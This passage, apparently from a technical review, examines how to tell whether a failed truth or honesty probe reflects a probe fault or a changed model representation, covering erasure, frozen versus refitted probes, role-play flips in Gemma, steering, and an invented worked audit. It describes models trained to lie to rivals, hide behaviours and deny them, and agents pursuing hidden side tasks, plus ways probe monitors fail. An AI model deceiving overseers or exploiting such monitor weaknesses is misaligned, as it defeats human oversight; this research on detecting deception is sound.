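The AUROC's excess over 0.5 is always between 0.50 and 0.60 times the correlation. This is close to a straight line, so the high R² is weaker evidence about language models than it first appears. The weighted cosine also requires a probe trained on target labels, and an auditor who has those labels can just measure the frozen probe's AUROC. The weighted cosine is mainly useful as a warning that a wide angle between two probes is poor evidence that the model changed.

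### Erasing directions to separate general from specific

A successful pooled probe may be reading one signal shared by all domains, or adding up several signals that each work in one domain. Ying and colleagues investigated this by erasing probe directions from the activations. If v is the unit vector along a probe's direction, replacing each activation h with h − (v·h)v removes everything that the probe could read.

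They trained a probe on all the domains, erased its direction, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until they had five orthogonal directions. The first was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. Next they erased directions shared by smaller groups of domains. Finally, they trained probes on one domain at a time and found directions that were accurate in that domain and near chance in the others. The activations therefore held both general and domain-specific directions, although ordinary training on one domain had not separated them.

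A second experiment erased everything a linear probe could use to read one kind of truth, then retrained probes on the others. Those probes still worked perfectly in their own domains, but transferred well to some other domains and failed completely in others. Some directions therefore seem to work for a few domains but not all.

The general direction could still be a sum of domain-specific signals. If truth lies along u in one domain and v in another, u + v is a general direction, and several copies of each signal would allow several such sums. Ying and colleagues suggest that such a sum may be why steering along their general direction did not improve the model's answers.

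Erasure can also fail without anyone noticing. When Jayabahu erased a truth direction from a Gemma-2-9B model's activations, a newly trained probe still read the bit perfectly. After Jayabahu erased two directions, a new probe scored 0.727 when the directions came from fewer examples than the activations' 3,584 dimensions, and 0.600 when they came from 4,000 examples. Even the lower score was slightly above the range from shuffled labels. An auditor should always train a new probe after erasing a direction to check that the property is gone.

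### Fifteen wordings of one instruction

Jayabahu's prompt ladder shows how refitting can make the model appear to change. The ladder has 15 wordings of the directive about rivals, from a hint to consider whether revealing the value is wise up to an order to lie every time. Jayabahu used Llama-3.1-8B with the same weights throughout and, for each wording, trained a probe on ally trials and scored it on rival trials.

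Jayabahu trained one probe on the reference wording's ally trials and froze it, and it scored 0.875 to 1.000 on the 14 other wordings. The refitted probes had scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on those wordings at the final layer, which on its own would have suggested that some wordings made the model reverse its representation of truth.

For the wording on which the refitted probe scored 0.080 on rival trials, the frozen probe scored 0.986, though both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials. A single linear probe could therefore read the truth in both roles, so the reversal was a fault in the refitted probe. The frozen probe was trained without labelled rival trials, but an auditor would need some to find out that it was the better probe.

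How often the model lied doesn't explain the spread either. Jayabahu compared pairs of wordings under which the model lied to rivals at rates within five percentage points of each other. The median difference in score within these pairs was 0.335 for the refitted probes and 0.025 for the frozen probe.

The "refitted" probes here were trained on new data from the new prompt, but still only on ally trials, which differs slightly from the usual comparison. A high score from a probe refitted on rival trials would have shown that the truth was readable in those trials. More than one rule fit the ally trials, and these probes' scores depended largely on which rule each probe learned.

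Activations can change even when a frozen probe's score stays steady. From layer 16 onwards, all 14 wordings moved the rival activations further from the reference than they moved the ally activations, but these changes had little effect on the frozen probe's ranking. Jayabahu used only one reference wording, so a probe frozen on a different wording might have done worse.

### A frozen probe that misled

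In another of Jayabahu's experiments, a frozen probe failed even though the information was still there. Jayabahu trained the probe on ally and rival trials in which the prompt stated the bit, then applied it unchanged to prompts where the model had to infer the bit. In the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, the frozen probe's AUROC fell to 0.282 at layer 32, while a probe refitted on the new prompts scored 1.000 from layer 24 onwards.

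The two scores come from different test trials, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The refitted linear probe could read the inferred bit, but an auditor with only the frozen probe might have concluded that the model had reversed or lost it. The two scores alone don't establish whether the probe or the model is at fault. Training a probe on both stated and inferred bits would help by showing whether one direction could read both.

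### From a base model to its successors

Auditors also freeze probes when a developer replaces a model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then used them unchanged on two successors of each model. These were the developer's chat version and a distilled version, which DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model.

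The training set, XSTest, has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. They are hard to tell apart by keywords because alarming words appear in both, as in questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on prompt types it had not seen, and also refitted a probe on each successor. The table gives AUROCs for the distilled models.

| Base model | Base probe on base model | Frozen on distilled model | Refitted on distilled model |
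|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Refitting the probe raised AUROC by at most about 0.03. On 1,974 prompts from a different benchmark, moving the frozen probe to the distilled model changed its AUROC by between −0.015 and +0.042. Results for the chat versions were similar. In all four families, one probe evidently worked on both the base model and its successor, although every distilled model came from the same training recipe.

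The probes still worked on the distilled models even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 30° to 35°. If rotation were the only cause of lost accuracy, and the classes were round Gaussian clouds, a frozen probe would keep a fraction of the separation between classes equal to the cosine of the rotation angle, or 82% to 86%. The frozen probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. The study also measured 38 control directions based on labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". These rotated by comparable amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

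The threshold carried over less well than the ranking. At their default threshold, the base probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but 38% to 68% of them on the distilled models.

Successful transfer also doesn't prove that the probes detect harmfulness itself. A classifier given only the text had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On the independent prompts it scored 0.640, close to the Llama-3.1-8B probe's 0.669. A probe that partly detects alarming language may transfer easily, because every successor receives the same words.

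### When a refitted probe succeeds too easily

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They gave each word a random label and trained probes to predict it. A language model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Small neural network probes were barely better than linear probes at identifying parts of speech but much better at memorising random labels, so their selectivity was far lower.

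An auditor can give each template or topic a random label and refit the probe to predict it. If the probe predicts these labels on new examples from the same templates or topics, it can recognise each one and memorise its label. Its success on the real property is then weak evidence unless it also works on held-out templates or topics. Shuffling the labels of individual examples instead leaves no pattern to learn, so it shows what score the whole training procedure gets by chance.

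Control tasks don't detect every case in which a probe computes something the model hasn't. In the queue prompts, separate linear probes could read both the larger quantity and the rule perfectly at layer 16, where a single linear probe could not read the bit. A small neural network could combine those two facts itself and score well on new templates. The auditor would then be measuring the network's ability to make the comparison, and would be wrong to conclude that the model had already made it. Training a separate probe for each fact, as Jayabahu did, helps identify such cases.

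### What broader training data adds

Training on many more examples may prevent some probe-side faults. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, half of them containing statements that the model should know are false. They trained four kinds of probe on activations from three large models, then tested whether the probes could identify the steps in which an AI agent pursued a hidden side task.

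Increasing the training set from about 39,000 examples to about 153,000 raised the AUROC in all 12 combinations of probe and model. All but one of the gains were below 0.03, and three were too small to distinguish from chance. Variety mattered less than quantity, since changing the number of families altered the average AUROC by at most 0.015 when the number of examples was fixed at 15,000 or 39,000.

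Ying and colleagues found a large benefit from pooling, which seems to conflict with this result, but they added examples from the domains where the narrower probes had failed. None of the 28 families came from the agent test, and adding more kinds of ordinary falsehood is unlikely to substitute for adding the kind that the probe misses.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their new probe on seven models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide a behaviour and deny it. The best probe in the earlier work separated these denials from honest answers with a median AUROC of 0.75, and the new probe reached 0.94.

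Broader training data can't explain all of the improvement, because the probe also changed. The new probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, while the old one read a single token at a single layer. Single-layer linear probes trained on the new data had medians of 0.74 to 0.86 in the deeper layers. Even at the best of those layers, the training data, the test questions and every other difference between the two studies together account for only about 0.11 of the improvement.

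### When a refitted probe finds nothing

A low score after refitting is weak evidence that the property is absent. The probe may be too simple, read the wrong layer or token, or need far more data than the auditor has. For one kind of probe on Kimi K3, increasing the number of examples from 39,000 to 153,000 raised the AUROC by 0.175, so with 39,000 examples the probe was still well below the score it could reach.

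An auditor can check whether there were enough target examples by training the same kind of probe on the same number of source examples. If 400 source examples give an AUROC of 0.95 and 400 target examples give 0.52, a shortage of data is a less likely explanation for the low target score. Plotting the target score against the number of examples also helps. If the score is still rising, the auditor should collect more examples before drawing a conclusion. Repeating the fit at other layers and with a more flexible probe narrows the possible explanations further, but a null result can show only that these probes could not read the property at these sites.

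A low score can leave it unclear whether the information is missing or the probe failed to find it. One of the seven models answers maths questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish, and denies underperforming. The new probe scored only 0.63 on these denials in a harder test that hid the model's written reasoning. The researchers had trained the probe on this model's own activations, but not on examples of its denials.

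Hollinsworth and colleagues then gave the activations to an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It scored 0.80 on the same denials, so the activations held some information that the probe had missed. The oracle read every layer, not just six. The probe's score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an earlier maths question that the model had answered wrongly. The researchers suspect that without this reminder, the model does not always believe that it has the hidden goal. If they are right, some of the denials labelled as lies were honest, and the probe was correct not to flag them.

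## Establishing that the model's representation has changed

A failed probe shows only that one way of reading the activations has stopped working. To conclude that the model's representation has changed, an auditor needs results that a badly trained probe wouldn't produce. For example, separate probes might read truth well in the source and target settings, each tested on held-out templates. If a pooled probe trained on the same amount of data fails in one of the two settings, the activations probably encode truth in two different ways that no single probe of that kind can read.

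Probes trained on the target may also fail, even when the same number of source examples would be enough to train a probe on the source. If no allowed probe can read the target, none can read both settings, so this is also a model-side fault. This conclusion holds only if the target labels are correct and the target texts contain enough evidence.

Most published evidence is weaker than this. Researchers typically show that a frozen probe's scores reverse or that the geometry of the activations shifts, but don't test whether a single probe could still read both settings.

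### Gemma on opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplying each answer in turn. They recorded the activation at the token "Yes" or "No" and trained a logistic regression probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. "Yes" was the factual answer to about half the questions, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising the word.

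They summarise the probe's performance with a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

A negative margin means the probe scores non-factual answers higher overall. The probe's constant b cancels in the subtraction, so an outdated threshold can't produce a negative margin. But a few questions with large gaps can outweigh many with small ones, so a negative margin doesn't mean every question flipped.

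In the first test, the user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The margin shrank sharply after this message and became negative after two examples of reversed answers. A direction trained on ethics questions flipped too, and Qwen3 14B showed noisier versions of both effects. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the probe may have been reading the answer the situation called for, as in the secret-bit game.

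Lampinen and colleagues suspected this, so they added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, still labelled according to the real facts. The new probe had to use a direction that worked whether or not the model was supposed to answer backwards.

### Flips that survived better training

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin on generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin on questions about each conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way:

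| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The steady results on generic questions are a useful control, because a misread token position, a new template or a general rotation of the activations would probably have damaged them too. The control is slightly weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled generic questions after these same conversations. But the pattern also held at other layers where the probe could read factuality reliably.

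Several variations suggest that the flip depends on the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the chakras margin part of the way back, but not above zero. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations. One about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect, and one about a language model gaining consciousness had somewhat more.

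Gemma hadn't written either of the replayed conversations, but a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself produced a similar flip. The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed weaker flips than the 27B version, and the 4B version changed little. The smallest model may just make less use of a long conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues show that a direction can stop tracking the facts within one conversation, even after training designed to prevent this. They did not train a probe on questions asked after these conversations, so it remains open whether another linear probe could have read the facts both before and after.

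### Three readings of the flip

Lampinen and colleagues prefer the interpretation that Gemma's representations follow the role it is playing while its underlying knowledge stays the same. The rapid swings during the argument fit this interpretation well, although the simplest one is that the conversation changed what Gemma represents as true.

The third reading is that the training labels still matched a second property, the speaker's beliefs. Opposite-day prompts separate the facts from the answer the situation calls for, but someone playing opposite day still knows the facts, so the factual answer in every training example is also the one the speaker believes. The speaker in the chakras conversation has false beliefs about chakras and ordinary beliefs about sound in space. A probe that tracked the speaker's beliefs would flip on chakras but not on sound in space, as this one did. The contrast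 between relevant and generic questions therefore can't rule out aliasing.

The role-play and aliasing readings may both be right. The verdict depends on whether the site also represents the facts independently of the speaker. An auditor can test this by training a probe on questions from several role-play conversations and on questions asked outside any conversation. The questions should cover every combination of true or false and endorsed or rejected by the speaker. The labels should record truth, and the test set should be whole conversations the probe hasn't seen.

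If that probe works, the earlier failure came from the probe. If it fails, but probes trained on a single conversation work on held-out questions from that conversation, the model encodes truth differently from one conversation to the next. If those probes also fail, the truth may not be readable there at all.

The held-out questions are essential because the activations have so many dimensions that some linear probe will almost always fit every training question, whatever has happened to the model's representation.

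One result favours aliasing. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues built themselves still tracked the truth when the model played a character with false beliefs. But they used Llama-3.3-70B and a persona prompt, which may change a model less than a long conversation does. For a new test, the chakras conversation would be better than one with questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", because researchers don't agree on the right answers to those.

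### Historical characters and a misaligned model

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, come close to this test. They made Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B play 15 characters from the past and measured how a truth probe scored four main kinds of statement:

| | The character would accept it | The character would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| True today | Facts already known in that era | Facts that the era disbelieved |
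| False today | Old errors, such as light travelling through an ether | False claims on the same topics |

Truth scores are on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1. In one experiment, after fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per character, Llama identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time. But the scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for facts that the era accepted. Qwen's results were similar. So the model could speak as Darwin without much change in the truth scores of his false beliefs.

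For all 15 characters, both prompting and fine-tuning lowered the scores of old errors, which the character would believe, less than those of false claims that the character would reject. The probe's direction therefore seems to carry some information about the character as well as about the facts.

It isn't clear why these shifts were so much smaller than Gemma's. Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own answers. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements made by the user, but got similar results when they placed the statements in the model's turn. The two studies also used different models, topics and lengths of role-play.

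Sturgeon and colleagues found a larger change in models with emergent misalignment, where narrow fine-tuning causes misbehaviour across many unrelated topics. In the misaligned Llama, false claims that denied historical atrocities or praised the people behind them moved 0.28 towards the true end. The model's behaviour shifted too. The researchers presented false claims from 13 categories as the model's own statements. It defended 56% of them when challenged and relied on them in 82% of follow-up questions.

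This comparison controls for refitting better than the others discussed here. The researchers trained a new probe on each model's activations and also applied the original model's probe unchanged. The original probe showed equal or larger shifts. The shift's appearance with both probes is more persuasive than the cosine of about 0.58 between their directions in Llama, which means little by itself because probes at wide angles to each other can give nearly the same scores.

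This is evidence that the model's representation changed, but not that the model is at fault. Both probes were trained on ordinary facts, and a pooled probe also trained on claims about atrocities might have marked those claims as false in both models. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and fine-tuning could change that too.

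### Base and chat models

Ying and colleagues found that probes for ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies less well in chat models than in base models. The AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in Llama-70B and from 0.74 to 0.59 in Llama-8B. The directions for ordinary truth and sycophantic lying were also less similar in the chat models. The smaller Llama and the Qwen models showed similar patterns.

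Each model had its own probes, so the comparison doesn't control for refitting. Chat training may have changed how the model represents sycophantic lies. It may also have changed which of several workable directions logistic regression found for ordinary truths.

An auditor could separate these explanations by applying the base model's probe unchanged to the chat model, using the same replies for both models. If the probe still scored about 0.74, the drop would come mainly from refitting. If it fell to about 0.62, the activations would have changed in a way that affected the probe. Tsatsos found that frozen probes for harmful requests still worked after this kind of transfer, so the test is practical.

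A drop of the second kind would still not prove that the chat model is at fault, because a pooled probe read both ordinary truths and sycophantic lies in that model. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. That's plausible, but they didn't alter the geometry to see whether sycophancy changed.

### Unfamiliar wording

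In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) refitted their probes, training and testing new ones on each altered version of a set of true and false statements. They altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging the word order to sound like Yoda, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They used ten models from four families and measured how unfamiliar a text was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the words lower probability.

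On simple statements in their original form, linear probes and small neural networks reading Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.96, and so did a method that asked the model whether each statement was true. All three did worse as the text became less familiar. The researchers trained the probes on the altered text, so an outdated direction can't explain why the probes' scores fell. The scores from asking the model fell even faster as perplexity rose, which suggests the problem was not confined to the probes.

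This is the right kind of evidence for a fault in the model, but some alterations may remove information from the text itself. A typo in a name can leave even a person unsure what the statement says, and a bad translation can change whether it is true. The probe may also need more training examples when the activations are messier. An auditor should therefore have people label the altered statements, and should also check that more training data doesn't help the probe.

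By contrast, refitted neural networks read negated statements about as well as the original statements, so Haller and colleagues attribute earlier failures on negations to the trained probes, not to the model. Translation lowered the scores without raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity, at least by this measure, can't be the whole explanation. The size of the drop also varied widely between models, with the steepest in Llama-3.1-70B and almost none in Gemma-3-4B, so a finding from one model is weak evidence about another.

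### Changes caused by added context

Instead of comparing trained probes, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared activations directly. For each statement, they instructed a model to answer "Yes" in one prompt and "No" in another, both with and without a passage of background text. They subtracted the activation for the false answer from the activation for the true one:

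v = h(true answer) − h(false answer)

They then measured the angle between v with the passage and v without it. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the angle was nearly 90 degrees in the early layers and smallest in the middle layers, then levelled off or grew again in the later ones.

Passages that contradicted what a model had learned produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average angle was 13 to 22 degrees larger for contradictory passages than for random text. Passages that agreed with the model often produced a smaller angle than random text. Random text is an important control because adding almost anything to a prompt changes the activations.

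This measurement has no probe to refit, but it cannot detect wrong truth labels. The correct answer is "Yes" for a true statement and "No" for a false one, so mislabelling a statement would reverse both of its vectors. The angle between them would stay the same, even if every statement were mislabelled. The ratio of the vectors' lengths, which Adarsh and colleagues use to measure whether context separates true from false, would not change either.

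These measurements show how context changes the difference between preparing to say "Yes" and preparing to say "No". Truth may contribute to that difference, but the angle can't isolate how much. A direct test of the model's representation of truth would be to train a probe on statements without context, then apply it unchanged to the same statements with context.

Adarsh and colleagues also selected their sample, keeping only statements for which a model followed the instructions in all four prompts. When the passage agreed with what Llama had learned, Llama followed the instructions on only 41% of statements. The statements it failed to contradict when instructed may be the ones where context affected it most.

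### What steering adds

Researchers intervene on a model by steering, which adds a direction to the activations, or by ablation, which removes one. These experiments can show that the model's answers depend on a direction, but they don't show whether a probe can read the property in both settings.

Jayabahu compared two directions in Gemma-2-9B in the secret-bit game, one from the probe trained only on ally trials and the other from the probe trained on both roles. The two directions were almost identical at layers 8 and 16, with cosines above 0.98, but by layer 32 the cosine had fallen to 0.60. Jayabahu then steered an instructed model as it answered rivals, adding each direction at layer 32 at strengths from strongly negative to strongly positive.

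| Direction added | Truthful answers to rivals when the bit was 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| From ally trials only | 16% to 93% |
| From both roles | 37% to 52% |

The ally-trained direction detected truth less well in the later layers but influenced the answer far more. A likely reason is that it partly tracked the answer the task prescribed, which is closer to what the model was about to say. In the reward-trained Gemma, the direction from both roles had even less influence. Adding it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation.

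These results don't show that the model uses its representation of the truth. Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial, so a push towards "1" makes the answer truthful when the bit is 1 and false when it is 0. Either the model's use of the true bit or a simple bias towards one answer could produce this pattern. The effect also depended on the layer. At layer 40 neither direction had much effect, even though the angle between them was wider than at layer 32.

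### Features that a probe weights and features that drive the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, break a probe's direction into smaller parts using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The truth probe of Bürger and colleagues still scored 0.98 even when the model was judging factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively.

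One ranking ordered the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and the other by how much a small change in each feature would move the model's preference between "True" and "False". Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features that best matched the probe were not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

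Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of 16 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed about 12% of answers, removing those closest to the probe's direction changed about 6%, and removing random features changed about 1%. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18%. The direction therefore affected the output, but a feature's alignment with the probe did not predict its effect well.

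The gap was smaller when the researchers chose features using half the statements and tested them on the rest. Removing features on both lists then changed 12.2% of answers, while removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%. These figures come from one layer of one model. Removing the shared features also biased the model towards "False" rather than making it honest. In a test on 800 statements, it turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

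### Why an intervention can't locate the fault

A weak effect on behaviour isn't evidence of a fault in the model, as an experiment by Tiwari and colleagues shows. Their probe read truth almost perfectly under deceptive instructions, even though removing many of the features it weighted hardly changed the model's answers.

An intervention can also mislead when an auditor repeats it in both settings. Suppose a coordinate x is positive for true statements and negative for false ones in the source, and later layers turn a positive x into the answer "True". In the target the model starts giving wrong answers, which could happen in at least two ways:

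| What changes in the target | Effect of increasing x | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers turn a positive x into "False" | Reversed | Still right |
| x becomes negative for true statements | Same as before | Backwards |

An auditor who relied on steering would reach the wrong verdict in two cases. If later layers have changed how they use x, steering has the opposite effect even though nothing is wrong with the representation. If x itself has reversed, steering works exactly as before, but no probe that reads only x can be right in both settings.

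Lampinen and colleagues found a reversal of this kind. Steering Gemma along one direction made it answer "Yes" more often when there was no conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made it answer "Yes" less often, while after the consciousness conversation it worked roughly as before. They read this direction from the token before the answer, but had found the factuality flip at the answer itself. To tell which row of the table applies, an auditor would need to score a frozen truth probe at the same token and layer as the steering.

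## A worked audit from failed probe to written verdict

This case and its numbers are invented. A developer monitors its chat model with an honesty probe, a logistic regression that reads one middle layer at the last token of each reply. The developer trained the probe on 2,000 factual questions, each followed by a true or false answer that the developer supplied. On held-out examples of the same kind, the probe ranks true replies above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The developer then tests it on 300 role-play transcripts in which the model plays a character, again with supplied answers (150 true, 150 false). The AUROC on these is 0.42.

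Real probes fail in much the same way. The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.862 when each reply followed the prompt that produced it, but 0.438 in the shared-character test by von Klinski and colleagues.

Before running any tests, the auditor writes down what would count as an answer. The property being probed is whether the reply is true, and only linear probes at the existing site are allowed. A probe counts as reading truth in a setting if its AUROC there is at least 0.85.

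### Running the tests

A second person relabels 50 of the transcripts and disagrees with one label. The probe reads the right token and uses the original rescaling. The model answers all 300 questions correctly when it isn't playing a character, so the labels match what it says by default. With 150 replies in each class, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.033, so 0.42 is about 2.4 standard deviations below chance. That is too low to dismiss as luck, but far from a complete reversal.

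An outdated threshold can explain a low accuracy but not a low AUROC. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of models that learn to bluff during reinforcement learning, describes a frozen probe that had an accuracy of 50.8% but an AUROC of 0.916. A refitted probe was 97.5% accurate.

The selection record suggests a more likely cause. Every training prompt asks for the correct answer, so the true reply is always the instructed one. The two differ in 176 of the role-play transcripts, where the character's prompt calls for a false answer, and match in 124, where it calls for a true one.

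Reweighting can't split the drop into its three terms because the source and role-play activations barely overlap. A classifier separates them almost perfectly, and after weighting, the 500 held-out source examples have an effective sample size of 12. At that size, a weighted error rate of 10% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The lack of overlap isn't evidence that the model is at fault.

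The auditor then scores the two groups of transcripts separately. Each group is half true and half false. Where the character's prompt calls for a true answer, the probe's AUROC is 0.96, and where it calls for a false one, 0.04. The probe is following the instructed answer, and this accounts for the overall score. The prompt calls for 62 of the 150 true replies and 88 of the 150 false ones, so a probe that reads only the instructed answer, with an AUROC of 0.96, should have an AUROC against truth of

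0.5 + (62/150 − 88/150) × (0.96 − 0.5) = 0.42

Real results would rarely agree this closely. The calculation is still useful because an observed score of 0.20 would have meant that something besides the instructed answer was involved.

The auditor still has to check whether a better probe exists. They write 1,000 new role-play examples with different characters and templates, half calling for true answers and half for false ones, and add 1,000 of the original examples. They train a pooled probe on these 2,000 examples, the same number used for the failed probe. It scores 0.94 on held-out source examples and 0.91 on the 300 transcripts, whose templates were not in its training data. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the transcript score is about 0.88 to 0.94, all of it above the required 0.85.

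The auditor decided whether each new reply would be true before writing it, and labels chosen in advance can leak into the wording. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examines a benchmark of regulatory cases whose text states the outcome, such as the size of a fine. Trivial baselines did so well on it that a probe's score could not be interpreted, and only two of six other benchmarks given the same check could be used to test a probe. In the invented audit, a classifier that only counts words scores 0.54 on the 300 transcripts, which is within the range expected from guessing.

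The auditor also repeats the whole procedure with shuffled labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends tests of this kind. In its example, a probe on a language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Twenty shuffled runs are enough for a basic test, because if the real score beats all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

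### The verdict these results allow

> The fault is in the probe. A linear probe at the same site can rank true replies above false ones in factual questions (AUROC 0.94) and in role-play (AUROC 0.91, on 150 true and 150 false replies in new templates). In the original training data, the true answer was always the instructed one. When the two differ, the original probe tracks the instructed answer or something that varies with it. Its failure is therefore not evidence that truth cannot be read in role-play.

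The phrase "or something that varies with it" is there because the model probably also assigns the instructed reply a higher probability, and the audit didn't separate the two.

The auditor numbers the assumptions so that a reader can dispute them one at a time:

1. The role-play labels record truth. The relabelled sample supports this. If many labels are wrong, the auditor has to recalculate every role-play score.
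2. The wording of the replies doesn't give the labels away. The word-counting classifier supports this, though a subtler pattern could escape it. If the assumption fails, the 0.91 may come from the style of the replies.
3. The 300 transcripts resemble the role-play that the developer cares about. Nothing in the audit tests this. If it fails, the verdict holds only for these kinds of character.

The verdict doesn't establish that the model represents truth in the same way in both settings, or that the model uses what the probe reads. It also doesn't justify using the pooled probe as a monitor, because the developer supplied every reply and the audit set no alarm threshold. Lies that the model composes itself would need a separate test.

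A verdict is also better off without the verb "encodes", because its meaning can vary even within one paper. Joshi and colleagues sort the language of interpretability papers by the evidence it implies. They class "is decodable from" and "predicts" as claims about association, "mediates" as a claim about the effects of interventions, and "encodes" and "represents" as stronger claims still. But the checklist at the end of their paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association.

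### If the pooled probe also fails

In a variant of this case with one result changed, the pooled probe still scores 0.94 on the source but only 0.55 on the role-play transcripts. The test set was large enough to show a modest signal, since 150 replies per class give a 90% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.60 at a 5% false alarm rate. Every reply states an answer, so texts without evidence aren't diluting the signal. Training on 1,000 source examples alone gives 0.93 on the source, while training on 1,000 role-play examples alone gives 0.54 on role-play, and doubling the role-play examples makes no difference. Linear probes at six other layers and three other token positions also stay near chance, as does a small neural network. The model still answers all 300 questions correctly when asked neutrally.

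> None of the tested probes reads truth in role-play. The audit covered linear probes at the listed sites and a small neural network at the original one. The same methods, with the same amount of data, read truth well in factual questions. This is evidence that the fault is in the model, for these probes and sites. The model answers the same questions correctly outside role-play, so it has not lost the facts.

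This verdict is narrower because one successful probe proves that a suitable probe exists, but no number of failures can prove that none does. The neural network's failure is the weakest evidence, because at the sample sizes Hai and Li tested, such networks often missed signals that linear probes detected. The report should therefore list every probe and site tried, including the unsuccessful ones, so that someone else can look where the auditor didn't. Jayabahu also recommends reporting a frozen probe's score beside those of the refitted probes.

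The neutral answers show that the model can produce the fact when someone asks for it, but they come from different prompts and so from different activations. The model may never retrieve the fact while playing a character who has no use for it, so these answers don't establish that it knows the truth and hides it during role-play. An easy next step is to end each transcript by asking the question out of character, then probe the activations at that answer. A correct answer would show that the fact is still available in that context, though not that the model had retrieved it earlier.

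### If nobody can check the labels

In a third version, the role-play questions are about the model's own aims, such as whether it is trying to prolong the conversation. Nobody knows the right answers, so a judge model reads the transcripts and guesses which 150 replies are honest.

Even if every score were the same as in the first version, including the pooled probe's 0.91, the first verdict would no longer follow. The pooled probe may have learned only to predict the judge's labels. If the judge is systematically wrong, the original probe may have been right about many of the cases it seemed to get wrong. Asking the model neutrally doesn't help, because a model that lies about its aims in character could also lie about them out of character.

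*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the general form of the problem. Let o be everything the auditor can record, here the text, the activations and the judge's labels, and let z be the hidden fact, here whether the model was honest. Any rule q(z | o) that links the two gives a joint distribution

p_q(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

and all of these distributions imply the same records. A million more transcripts would determine p(o) almost exactly and leave q as uncertain as before.

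> The cause of the failure is not identified, because the scores fit at least three explanations. The original probe may have been badly trained. Alternatively, there may be no probe at this site that can read the model's honesty about its aims, and the pooled probe may predict only the judge's labels. Or the judge's labels may be wrong and the original probe partly right. More transcripts labelled by this judge would not distinguish between these explanations.

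*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise recommends reporting every explanation that fits, rather than an arbitrary one. Some findings still hold, including the finding that the original probe follows the instructed answer. That one doesn't depend on the judge, because the auditor knows what each character's prompt called for.

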